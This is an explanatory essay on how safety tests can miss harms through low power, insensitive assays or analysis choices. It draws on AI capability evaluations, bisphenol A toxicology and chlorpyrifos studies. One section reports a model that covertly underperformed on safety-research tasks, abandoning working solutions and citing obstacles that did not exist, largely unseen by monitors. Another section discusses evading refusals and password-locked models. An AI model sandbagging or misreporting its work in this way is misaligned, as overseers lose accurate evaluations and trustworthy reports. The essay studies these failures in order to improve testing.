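After 20 clean trials, a model might still fail one time in seven. After 2,000, it might still fail 15 times in every 10,000 uses, which could mean many failures in a popular product. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures and adds that "zero is not a rate". If a model passes all 2,000 runs both before and after safety training, the tester cannot tell whether the training helped. The paper proposes altering the model so that failures become common, measuring them there, and extrapolating back to the original. This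 saves many trials, but the estimate is accurate only if the extrapolation is.

Some safety tests run each prompt only a few times. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three attempts. By the formula above, three attempts without a failure rule out only failure rates over 63% for that pair. A few prompts caused most of the failures, so a test that happened to omit them would make the models look much safer.

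*The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares single answers from a small Llama model with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. The single answer misclassified about 7.5% of prompts, and the errors could go in either direction. The majority standard is also lenient, since a prompt that draws a harmful answer 9 times out of 20 still counts as safe. That might be acceptable for mild rudeness, but not for dangerous instructions, where one leak is enough to cause harm.

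The formula also assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce families of similar prompts from a few templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test's 500 prompts then give about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean run rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

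### Eight benchmarks and a one per cent harm rate

Developers also use safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, to show that a new model is safer than an old one. Kaur calculated the power of eight benchmarks to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for a set of 250 prompts to 59.3% for a set of 2,100. On the smallest set, the older model would give an average of 2.5 harmful answers and the newer one 1.25, and random variation can easily obscure this difference.

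To reach 80% power, a developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the same number, and it gives 16% and 59% power for the smallest and largest sets, close to Kaur's simulations. The smallest set tests whether models refuse harmless requests and the largest is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither measures harmful output. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely cited benchmarks that do try to draw out harmful answers, had 22.6% and 18.7% power. Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, so the percentages describe power at those rates and do not rank the benchmarks.

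A safety test with too little power to compare two models can still provide evidence when it finds no harmful answers, as much of Kaur's paper argues. Suppose an observer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. The model would get through AdvBench's 520 prompts without a harmful answer about 0.5% of the time at the higher rate and about 7.4% of the time at the lower rate. A clean run should therefore cut the observer's estimated probability that the rate is 1% from 50% to about 7%. If the candidate rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run would cut the probability of the higher rate only to 44%.

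Kaur also calculates that at the 1% rate, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. A model with that rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, so a single harmful answer, like a clean run, is evidence for the safer model. At lower rates, a single harmful answer is evidence of danger, and stronger evidence than a clean run.

The number of prompts needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts out undecided, regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and wants to distinguish a given harm rate from one half as large. The regulator would need 915 prompts with no harmful response at a rate of 1%, about 9,200 at 0.1%, about 92,000 at 0.01%, and more than 900,000 at 0.001%. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most a developer could feasibly run and concludes that benchmarks cannot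 certify safety against the rarest harms, which requires other evidence. The 100,000 limit is an assumption, and computing costs may fall, but writing that many independent prompts would still be difficult.

A small test can still be informative if it sharply separates safe models from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled team that tries repeatedly to draw out a dangerous capability succeeds against 90% of models that have it and wrongly reports success against 10% of those that don't. One failed campaign by this team provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But the hundred or so prompts the team might send during a campaign count as one trial, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. A developer that counted them separately would greatly overstate its evidence.

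### Making absence the thing to prove

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the usual starting assumption in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The developer chooses a threshold, such as a 1% success rate on a dangerous task, and must reject the hypothesis that the model's success rate is at least that high. A short test therefore can't show that the capability is absent. With a 1% threshold and the usual 5% error rate, the developer needs at least 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with at most one.

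This gives a developer with a safe model a reason to run more trials. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will get through 299 trials without a success only 74% of the time, but it will have at most one success in 473 trials about 92% of the time.

The two authors also propose a sequential test, which lets the developer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They found that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a 0.1% success rate from a 1% rate, with 80% power. The developer tracks how many times more likely the results are under the lower rate than under the higher one. Each failure multiplies this ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. The developer can claim absence when the ratio reaches 16, which takes 307 trials if none succeed, compared with 473 in the fixed test. Stopping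 early does not bias the result, because the developer fixes the stopping rule in advance.

When the developer has to prove that harm is absent, the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests makes safety harder to claim instead of making harm harder to detect. A developer testing ten capabilities would need 528 clean trials for each one instead of 299.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests that were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The developers may still have been right that their models lacked the capabilities, but they did not have enough evidence to know it.

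### Early studies with human participants

The first studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks were small by any of these standards. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described one from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with 15 teams of three people. For each of four scenarios, two teams had the internet and a chatbot, a different one for each team. RAND found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without chatbots. Each team produced a single plan, so, as with the hives, the 45 participants did not provide 45 independent results.

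Partway through its study, RAND added a team with experience of language models, after other teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features. The new team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. The researchers inferred that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. If so, a modest effect of the chatbots would have been hard to detect among so few teams. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models likewise found no significant uplift in planning chemical or biological attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4 study from the same period had more participants, and the 153-person laboratory trial was larger still.

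These studies tested models far less capable than the best available today, so their results are of little use for judging current risk. They matter mainly because they set a precedent for announcing "no significant uplift" from tests of a few dozen people.

### Unavoidable and convenient smallness

Some tests are small because a larger one would be impractical or unsafe. Bee trials need isolated fields, and human trials need volunteers, supervisors and experts to mark the results. Tests of weapons knowledge also involve information hazards, the risk that spreading accurate information will help someone cause harm. Writing a realistic test requires writing down parts of a workable attack, so there are good reasons to limit how many tasks are written and how many people see them.

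Developers can still run the same dangerous task many times without writing a new one, although repeats provide less information than new tasks would. They can also publish the number of trials, the number of failures and the upper bound on the harm rate without revealing the tasks, but few do. Kaur reviewed nine public reports on leading models and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

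Cost is a weaker excuse for small safety tests at large AI companies than at universities. Walsh reported that OpenAI paid its expert participants $100 an hour. At that rate, paying the 350 participants needed for a well-powered version of the hypothetical forty-person trial would cost $280,000 for an eight-hour day. Recruitment and marking would add to this, but a company that trains leading models can afford it. Cost better explains small samples in studies that take weeks in a secure laboratory.

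Outsiders can rarely tell why a company chose a small sample, but they can check whether it calculated the test's power beforehand and whether its conclusion is cautious enough for the sample size. Syngenta had a legitimate reason for using so few fields, since the guidelines of the time accepted it, but that reason does not support the conclusion of low risk. A company has more to explain than Syngenta did if it runs thousands of trials to show that its new model is more capable and only dozens to show that it is not dangerous.

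Schick and his co-authors went too far in thinking that there is no point in running a trial if adequate power is impossible. Their reason was that people often take a nonsignificant result to mean a small effect. But several weak trials can give a useful answer when combined, and a small trial may still catch a very large harm. Combining trials works only if companies publish all of their small ones, including those whose estimates pointed towards harm.

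## Tests that cannot register the harm

A trial's design can make harm impossible to detect, even if the trial is large, its records are careful and its analysis is honest. Adding subjects does not fix this. Toxicologists have argued about this for more than twenty years in the case of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used to make polycarbonate plastic and the resin lining of food cans.

### Bisphenol A and the split by funder

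Chemists have known since 1936 that BPA acts like the hormone oestrogen. Older animal studies had found harm at the lowest dose they tested, 50,000 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight a day. The US Environmental Protection Agency divided that dose by 1,000 to set a safe daily intake of 50 µg per kilogram. In 1998 the biologist Frederick vom Saal and his colleagues at the University of Missouri reported that feeding pregnant mice 2 or 20 µg per kilogram a day, both below that limit, altered the reproductive organs of their male offspring, and that the higher dose also reduced sperm production.

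*An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2005) reports that 94 of the 115 low-dose animal studies published by December 2004 found significant effects. More than 90% of the government-funded studies found effects, and none of the industry-funded ones did. *Large effects from small exposures. II. The importance of positive controls* (vom Saal and Welshons, 2006) reports that there were 11 industry-funded studies by July 2005.

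Chance can't explain such a clean split, but the split does not show which side was wrong. P-hacking, unpublished null results and the testing of several outcomes per study could all have inflated the 94. Vom Saal, one of the people who did the counting, had a stake too, since he had made the original discovery. A better way to judge the industry studies is to ask whether they could have detected an effect of BPA if there was one.

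### Why a null result needs a positive control

Researchers include a positive control, a case known to produce the effect, to show that their test can detect it. For BPA, the usual choice is a potent synthetic oestrogen such as diethylstilbestrol (DES). If DES changes the animals and BPA does not, the null result counts as evidence that BPA is not acting as an oestrogen at that dose. If neither does anything, the animals may be unresponsive to any oestrogen. Less obviously, oestrogen from another source, such as the feed, may already have stimulated every animal as far as it will go, so the untreated animals look just like the treated ones. Vom Saal and Welshons argue that without a positive control, researchers can say only that they failed to find an effect.

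A test that cannot register a harm lacks what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common rules for testing medicines, defines this in guideline E10, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a company compares a new drug with an established one and finds no difference, both drugs may work, or neither may have worked in that trial, perhaps because the patients were only mildly ill or skipped their pills. Adding a placebo group helps distinguish these cases. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a real effect. E10 warns against assuming that a trial has assay sensitivity, because in conditions such as depression even well-run trials often fail to show that an effective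 drug works.

### Rats, mice and a control that failed

An industry-funded study by Tyl and colleagues (2002) found no effects of low doses of BPA and had no positive control. It used more than 8,000 rats, according to *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008), but they belonged to a strain that shows effects of this kind only at 50 µg or more per kilogram of ethinylestradiol, the oestrogen in contraceptive pills. Women on the pill take about 0.3 µg per kilogram. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program responded that researchers should choose animals based on their responsiveness, "not on convenience and familiarity". Convenience is enough to explain the choice, because toxicologists had long used this kind of rat and nothing in the study would have alerted them to the problem.

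A second group of studies did include DES, and it had no effect. Cagen, Waechter and colleagues (1999), in *Normal reproductive organ development in CF-1 mice following prenatal exposure*, tried to repeat the Missouri experiments as closely as they could. They tested BPA at four doses from 0.2 to 200 µg per kilogram and gave another group 0.2 µg of DES, the dose at which vom Saal had reported the greatest effect on the prostate. Neither chemical changed the prostate, the sperm count or anything else they measured. Cagen and colleagues took the DES result as evidence against the idea that tiny doses of oestrogen harm a developing animal. Ashby and colleagues published a parallel industry study with the same outcome that year.

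Vom Saal and Welshons thought both experiments had failed. The plastics industry's trade body had called the DES group a positive control when it presented the design at a press conference in 1998, but neither article clearly identified it as one. The untreated mice in Ashby's study also had larger prostates than untreated mice in Missouri, which suggested that some other source of oestrogen had reached them. The National Toxicology Program's panel advised that when a positive control fails, it may be prudent to declare the study inadequate and repeat it, regardless of the results in the other groups. A later programme panel rejected both studies as unusable.

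Cagen's interpretation had some basis, because the evidence that 0.2 µg of DES enlarges the prostate came from vom Saal's own laboratory, whose findings the study was meant to check. When DES showed no effect, either the experiment could not detect one or the earlier DES finding was wrong, and the data could not show which. A positive control is useful only if both sides accept beforehand that it works. The panel also noticed that studies found effects of both BPA and DES or of neither. This pattern suggests that results depended on how sensitive each laboratory's animals were, though laboratories prone to false positives could also produce it.

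### The industry's reply

The industry answered that its experiments were larger. Process Engineering's *Research findings cast doubt on endocrine 'cornerstone'* (2000) describes a replication sponsored by chemical producers, apparently the one by Cagen's team. It used 28 mice per dose group and examined 548 male offspring, compared with seven and 25 in vom Saal's study. Jim Lamb, a toxicology adviser on a National Academy of Sciences panel, said he was inclined to regard the replication as "more powerful, sensitive and reliable" than the original.

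The reply is a good argument against vom Saal's findings, because small studies with striking results often turn out to be wrong, and a failed replication four times the size should lower confidence in the original findings. But it does not address the objection about DES. If stray oestrogen had already enlarged every prostate, the mice could not respond to DES, so there was no difference to detect, and 28 mice per group had the same 5% chance of a significant result as seven.

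A later study by Tyl's group partly answered the objection by including a positive control that worked. The control was estradiol, the natural hormone, and it took 100 to 200 µg per kilogram to produce an effect. Myers and colleagues argued that mice needing so much estradiol could not reveal the effects of human-level doses of a substance about 1,000 times weaker. But two of those colleagues, vom Saal and Welshons, had written earlier that the gut absorbs only about 3% of estradiol, which makes it a poor control when swallowed. The high dose may therefore reflect the hormone more than the mice. Still, a control with a strong effect shows only that a test can detect strong effects, so the control's effect needs to be about as small as the harm in question.

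US and European regulators had given these studies special weight because the laboratories followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on record-keeping, equipment and animal care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced the rules in 1978, during a fraud scandal at a large testing company. The rules make it harder to invent data, but Myers and colleagues pointed out that they do not require a sensitive assay or a suitable animal.

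### Later evidence and divided regulators

US agencies tried to settle the dispute with a joint project called CLARITY-BPA. Government scientists dosed rats from before birth for up to two years, using five doses of BPA from 2.5 to 25,000 µg per kilogram a day and two doses of ethinylestradiol as positive controls. They also sent tissue to 14 university teams without revealing which animals had received what. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer, 2025) quotes the project's main report, in which the higher ethinylestradiol dose, 0.5 µg, had clear oestrogenic effects in females. BPA produced scattered differences with no consistent pattern below 25,000 µg, and some possible effects at that dose. Badding and her co-authors, who work for a consultancy and for the plastics maker Covestro, argue that even those possible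 effects should not count as harmful.

The working control makes this null result much more informative than the earlier ones. If BPA is about 1,000 times weaker than ethinylestradiol, the 0.5 µg control corresponds to roughly 500 µg of BPA, so the absence of consistent effects at 2,500 µg is good evidence against ordinary oestrogenic harm at that dose. The 2.5, 25 and 250 µg doses are below that equivalent, so the control does not show that the study could detect oestrogenic effects at those doses. Vom Saal's theory is that small doses can have effects that larger ones do not, so a null result at a high dose does not refute it.

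Specialists still interpret the project's results differently. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors*, a 2021 review, finds no evidence of consistent low-dose effects on the tissues that respond to oestrogen. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a 2023 commentary, points to effects in the brain, prostate, ovary, heart and other organs at the lowest dose. It also says the European Medicines Agency mistakenly argued that BPA did not affect a certain type of immune cell in CLARITY-BPA, when nobody in the project had measured those cells.

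The immune system mattered because the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had based its new limit on immune effects. EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023) cut the tolerable daily intake from 4 micrograms per kilogram to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction, and concluded that current exposure was a health concern for all age groups. In 2015, EFSA had found no concern from food. Germany's risk assessment agency, the BfR, rejected the new limit as inappropriate, partly because it questioned whether the immune changes in mice were harmful or relevant to people. The European Commission sided with EFSA and announced a ban in *Commission adopts ban of Bisphenol A in food contact materials* (2024). According to Ineris' *Ban on bisphenol A and other bisphenols in materials and articles*, the ban has applied since 20 July 2026, with some exemptions. The FDA's *Bisphenol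 A (BPA)* (2010, last updated November 2014) calls BPA "safe at the current levels occurring in foods".

### Floor effects in the 2025 laboratory trial

In trials of AI uplift, the outcome that researchers choose to measure can hide an effect, much as an unresponsive rat can. The 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier is a good example because its team ran it carefully and reported its weaknesses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together modelled how someone might build a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial randomly gave 77 participants access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only.

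The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

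This is a floor effect. When a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, both groups score near zero, and the test does not detect help that takes people from hopeless to nearly competent. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimated 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

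One task, growing cells, had room for a difference to appear. On that task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, compared with 68.8% of the AI group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, the rates were 62.5% and 79.7%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. These gains are not conclusive, because the trial tested several tasks and people who keep attending may differ from people who drop out.

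Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. The steps are not independent, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four. If they were independent coin tosses, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 180,000 tries. A model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96% for each task that AI helped people get further. After seeing the results, the team fitted a second model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit. The upper limit matches that of the main result only by coincidence.

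Nothing in the trial suggests bias towards a null result. The team registered its main outcome in advance, an independent statistician assigned the groups, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the team made the virus task five times easier to pass, which would tend to raise pass rates. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

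### Large gains in a trial on computers

In a second trial, participants worked only on computers, answering biology questions and solving problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for some sets. Access to AI models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The team described this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the change, since 17% is about three and a half times 5%. Novices with AI also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

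These results are consistent with the laboratory trial. A novice can get better answers about a procedure without becoming better at carrying it out, and most of the laboratory participants' problems involved their hands, eyes and choice of materials. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. In DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents.

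One of the eight problem sets also shows how a test can remove the advantage it is trying to measure. In a long virology problem, there was no real difference between novices with AI, who scored 0.534, and those without, who scored 0.582. Both groups had received the published paper that described the key method. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this left AI with less to contribute, because novices had to read the right source but not find it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. A company that reported only this problem would have reported an accurate but misleading null result.

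The table shows how far each of these outcomes supports a conclusion about AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Few novices finish in eight weeks, with or without AI; a benefit of up to about 2.6-fold remains possible |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | AI may help with one common laboratory skill |
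| Reaching intermediate steps | Ahead on 21 of 22 | Ahead on 1 of 22 | AI probably helps novices get started and get further, but not necessarily finish |
| Accuracy on computer-based problems | Over 17% | About 5% | AI greatly improves novices' answers, which may not carry over to practical work |

The outcome would not support a developer who cited the first row as evidence that its model gives no help, or a critic who cited the last as evidence that novices can now make weapons. The laboratory trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested mid-2025 models with users who had four hours of training. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using it to estimate the worst case.

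### Weak elicitation

Testers can also miss a capability by not trying hard enough to draw it out. Refusals are the simplest cause. If a model could answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses four out of five, it scores 12%. That score may reflect what an ordinary user gets, but it understates the model's capability. A determined user may find a way past the refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. When the team tested models without participants on the long virology problem, it scored refusals as zero, so those scores are probably too low. Hong's team avoided the problem by using models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

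Giving the model no tools has a similar effect. A model that can run its code, read the error and try again will solve programming problems that it gets wrong when it has to write the whole answer without testing it. Too few attempts also lower the score. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, ten independent attempts give it a 40% chance of at least one success, and fifty give it 92%. The extra attempts matter in practice only if the user can recognise the successful one. A hacker can see that a program has broken into a system, but a novice with fifty laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which one works.

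One reported comparison suggests that elicitation can greatly affect a model's score. RE-Bench, built by the independent evaluator METR, is a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning. A score of 0 matches the starting solution the model receives, 1 matches a strong reference solution, and scores can go above 1. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reportedly measured an average score of 0.21 for one of its models, while METR measured 0.51 for the same model. If a safety threshold had been set at 0.4, they would have reached opposite conclusions.

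The two organisations may have used different time limits, supporting software or numbers of runs, and averages over a few runs vary widely, so the gap does not show that Anthropic held back. But when two competent testers disagree, the higher score is usually the better guide to the model's ability, and even the 0.51 may be too low. Testers can easily miss an ability, but they rarely elicit one the model lacks unless it exploits a flaw in the scoring.

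The biology trials show the same kind of shortfall among human users. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 0.253, while the best model working alone scored 0.492. Copying the model's answers would have nearly doubled their score. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although much of the work involved judging by eye whether cells were healthy. Better use of AI might not have helped, since Hong and colleagues found that people who used it more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But a trial of untrained users measures the model and the users' skill with it together, and users' skill will improve even if the model does not.

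### Models that do worse on their own

All of these tests assume that the model does its best when asked. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported evidence against that assumption in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed its GPT-6 Astra model abandoning solutions that worked and citing obstacles that did not exist. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance.

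The result suggests that a model's score can depend on what the task appears to be for. Anyone who had seen only the tasks presented as safety research would have underestimated the model's performance by more than a third. These tasks were not dangerous-capability evaluations, and the result does not show that any model has hidden a dangerous skill. But dangerous-capability evaluations may be especially exposed to this problem, because their questions often reveal their purpose and a model trained to avoid causing harm has been trained to be unhelpful with the material they cover.

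OpenAI measured the gap by giving matched tasks different stated purposes. Evaluators could apply the same method to dangerous capabilities by pairing each sensitive task with a harmless one of equal difficulty. A much lower score on the sensitive version would suggest that something other than ability was limiting the model. The difficulty is showing that the two versions are equally hard.

### What a positive control for an AI evaluation would be

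The most direct positive control would be to run the same test on the new model and on a model known to have the capability. Developers could do this without a dangerous model by training a model to perform a harmless but difficult task and to conceal the skill unless the prompt contains a password. They could then ask a testing team that doesn't know the password to find the skill. If the team fails, its failure to find a dangerous capability in the new model is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

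Repeating this with several models would measure the team's detection rate. Kaur's hypothetical team has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, so a failed search should reduce an observer's estimate that the capability is present from 50% to 10%. If the control showed that the team finds the capability only 30% of the time when it is present, a failed search would reduce the estimate only to about 44%.

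In a trial with human participants, the control could be a group of novices who get help from an experienced biologist. If these novices also finished the workflow about 6% of the time, the researchers would know that eight weeks was too short for any kind of help to register. If 40% of them finished, a low rate in the AI group would be much stronger evidence that the model gives little help. Finding and paying the experts would take up much of the budget. A small pilot with expert help might give most of the benefit by showing, before the main trial began, whether the workflow was too hard.

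Evaluators also need to monitor the group without AI, since participants who secretly use a chatbot can hide an effect, as stray oestrogen in the feed can in an animal study. Both trial teams took precautions, and Hong's team blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and network. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Keeping AI out of the comparison group will become harder as search engines and office software build it in.

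The BPA dispute suggests that the control should be about as weak as the capability that would worry the developer, because a test that detects an expert-level hacker may still miss a model that is just good enough to help an amateur. The control should also match the kind of harm, since a control for software skills would not show that a biology test works. A control that uses another model cannot rule out that the new model is underperforming, so matched tasks would still be necessary.

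The developer should name the control in writing before the test and commit to repeating the evaluation if the control fails. A failed control deprives the company of the null result it wants just when the launch date is near. Without that commitment, staff could easily persuade themselves that the control had been a poor one. They could also report it as one more thing that had no effect, which vom Saal and Welshons accused the BPA researchers of doing.

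## Analysis choices that turn a difference into a null result

A trial can record a harm and still end in a null result, because the result also depends on which measurements the analysts use, how they combine them and how strict a test they apply. Readers can rarely check these decisions without the raw data. Researchers used freedom-of-information requests to get the data from two studies of the insecticide chlorpyrifos sponsored by its manufacturer, Dow. They found effects in both studies at doses where the original reports showed none.

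### The missing baseline day

The insecticide chlorpyrifos blocks cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need to work normally, in people as well as insects. A fall in cholinesterase activity in the blood is an early sign of exposure. In 1971, Frederick Coulston and his colleagues at Albany Medical College gave chlorpyrifos to volunteers in a New York prison, which was common practice then but would be unethical now. They split 16 men into four equal groups. One group took a placebo, and the others took 0.014, 0.03 or 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day.

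The researchers were looking for the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose at which a study finds no harm. Regulators use this level as a starting point for exposure limits. Finding no harm often means finding no statistically significant difference, so a null result leads to looser limits.

At the highest dose, enzyme activity in blood plasma fell to 34% of its starting level within nine days, and the team stopped the dosing. Colin Park, a Dow statistician, compared each treated group with the placebo group and got a p-value of 0.12 for the group given 0.03 mg per kilogram a day. Coulston's 1972 report to Dow therefore gave that as the safe dose.

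Sheppard, McGrew and Fenske (2020), in *Flawed analysis of an intentional human dosing study*, repeated the analysis with Park's method. They could reproduce his result for the 0.03 mg group only by leaving out the second of two baseline days, when the men gave blood before treatment. Park had used both baseline days for the other two doses. With both days included, the difference at 0.03 mg was significant (p = 0.012). The difference at 0.014 mg was not (p = 0.41), so by the study's own method the safe dose should have been 0.014 mg, less than half the reported figure.

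Park left out one day of data, which removed only eight of 80 measurements but raised the p-value tenfold. He was testing whether the gap between treated and untreated men changed over time. The omitted day held half of the measurements taken before treatment, which show what the gap was without the chemical.

Sheppard and colleagues call the omission "a form of data falsification". Their reanalysis shows that Park treated the groups inconsistently, but not why. He was working by hand with a method that needed matching measurement days, and the groups had started on different dates, so he had to realign the dates for every comparison. He could conceivably have made an honest mistake, but that would not explain why he treated the second baseline day as usable for two groups and not for the third.

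Averaging over the whole treatment period also made the effect look smaller. Coulston's team reported that enzyme activity in the 0.03 group averaged 87% of the placebo group's level, but activity was still falling, and the average included the first days, when it had barely changed. On the final day, activity was 77% of the placebo level and, according to the report itself, 70% of the men's own starting level. In 1973, international food safety experts read the same report and set the safe dose at 0.014, apparently without checking the statistics.

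The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was less careful. In 1984 one of its reviewers called the effect at 0.03 mg "equivocal" and recommended using the study only as supplementary data. Less than a week later, the same reviewer proposed 0.03 mg as the basis for regulation without mentioning the study's weaknesses. The agency relied on that figure until 1999 and allowed chlorpyrifos in homes during that time. Sheppard and colleagues think a lower figure would probably have led to tighter limits, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

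They also applied a newer method that analyses all the doses together and assumes that the effect builds up steadily. It found a significant decline even at 0.014 mg in five of six versions, which would mean that the study had found no safe dose. This result depends on more modelling choices than the repeat of Park's analysis, and there were still only four men per group. According to a statement from the University of Washington, Fenske, one of the reanalysts, had published research on chlorpyrifos residues in homes and had sat on the EPA's review board for human studies when Dow asked the board not to examine this one. Neither fact affects the p-value of 0.012, which comes from applying the original formula to the complete data.

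### A local effect in the rat brain

In 1998, a contract laboratory gave pregnant rats 0.3, 1 or 5 mg of chlorpyrifos per kilogram a day and measured nine dimensions of their pups' brains. At the highest dose the pups had smaller brains, which the laboratory blamed on undernutrition because the mothers were ill and eating less. Undernutrition should shrink the whole brain, so the laboratory averaged the reductions across brain regions and found an average similar to the loss in brain weight. The EPA called this an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data". Averaging can hide a change in a single region, because if one of nine regions shrank by 10% and the others did not change, the average reduction would be only 1.1%.

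For *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides* (2018), Mie, Rudén and Grandjean obtained the raw data and divided the height of each pup's cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, by the pup's brain weight. In 11-day-old pups, this ratio was 8–11% lower at the low and middle doses than in untreated pups. At the highest dose, the cerebellum and the whole brain were both smaller, so the ratio hardly changed. The laboratory had reported no effects on the brain at the two lower doses.

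They also objected that the laboratory had used a significance threshold of 0.02 for most of the study instead of the usual 0.05, and had changed its statistical plan after seeing the data. They added that its positive control had failed, because lead, which is known to harm the developing brain, had no effect on the pups' behaviour. The stricter threshold alone would reduce a test's power from 80% to about 68%.

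Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues (2019) defended the study in *Letter to the editor regarding “safety of safety evaluation of pesticides”*. They explained that the laboratory had first processed only the brains from the untreated and high-dose groups, as was normal at the time. The other brains spent 39 more days in preservative, which shrinks tissue, and this could have produced the smaller cerebellums. The middle-dose animals showed no such difference as adults, and the pups' behaviour and brain tissue appeared normal. The 0.02 threshold followed recommendations by the statistician John Tukey, and the EPA had suggested the changes to the plan. Juberg and colleagues attributed the failed control to the form and dose of lead, and noted that other controls had worked.

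In *Response to Juberg et al* (2019), Mie, Rudén and Grandjean replied that the study's description of its methods contradicted the delay. Preservative is not known to shrink only the cerebellum, and no other region was smaller at the lower doses. Brains from middle-dose adult females were documented as having spent longer in preservative, but their cerebellums had not shrunk. The three also wrote that Tukey's paper did not recommend 0.02, and that they had found a significant effect on the high-dose pups' activity that the laboratory had not reported.

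Both sides had possible conflicts of interest. A correction by Juberg and colleagues disclosed that two of the letter's five authors worked for Dow companies, which the original letter had not declared. Two of the critics had testified as experts in Swedish court cases about pesticides, and the third was an editor of the journal, though he did not handle the paper.

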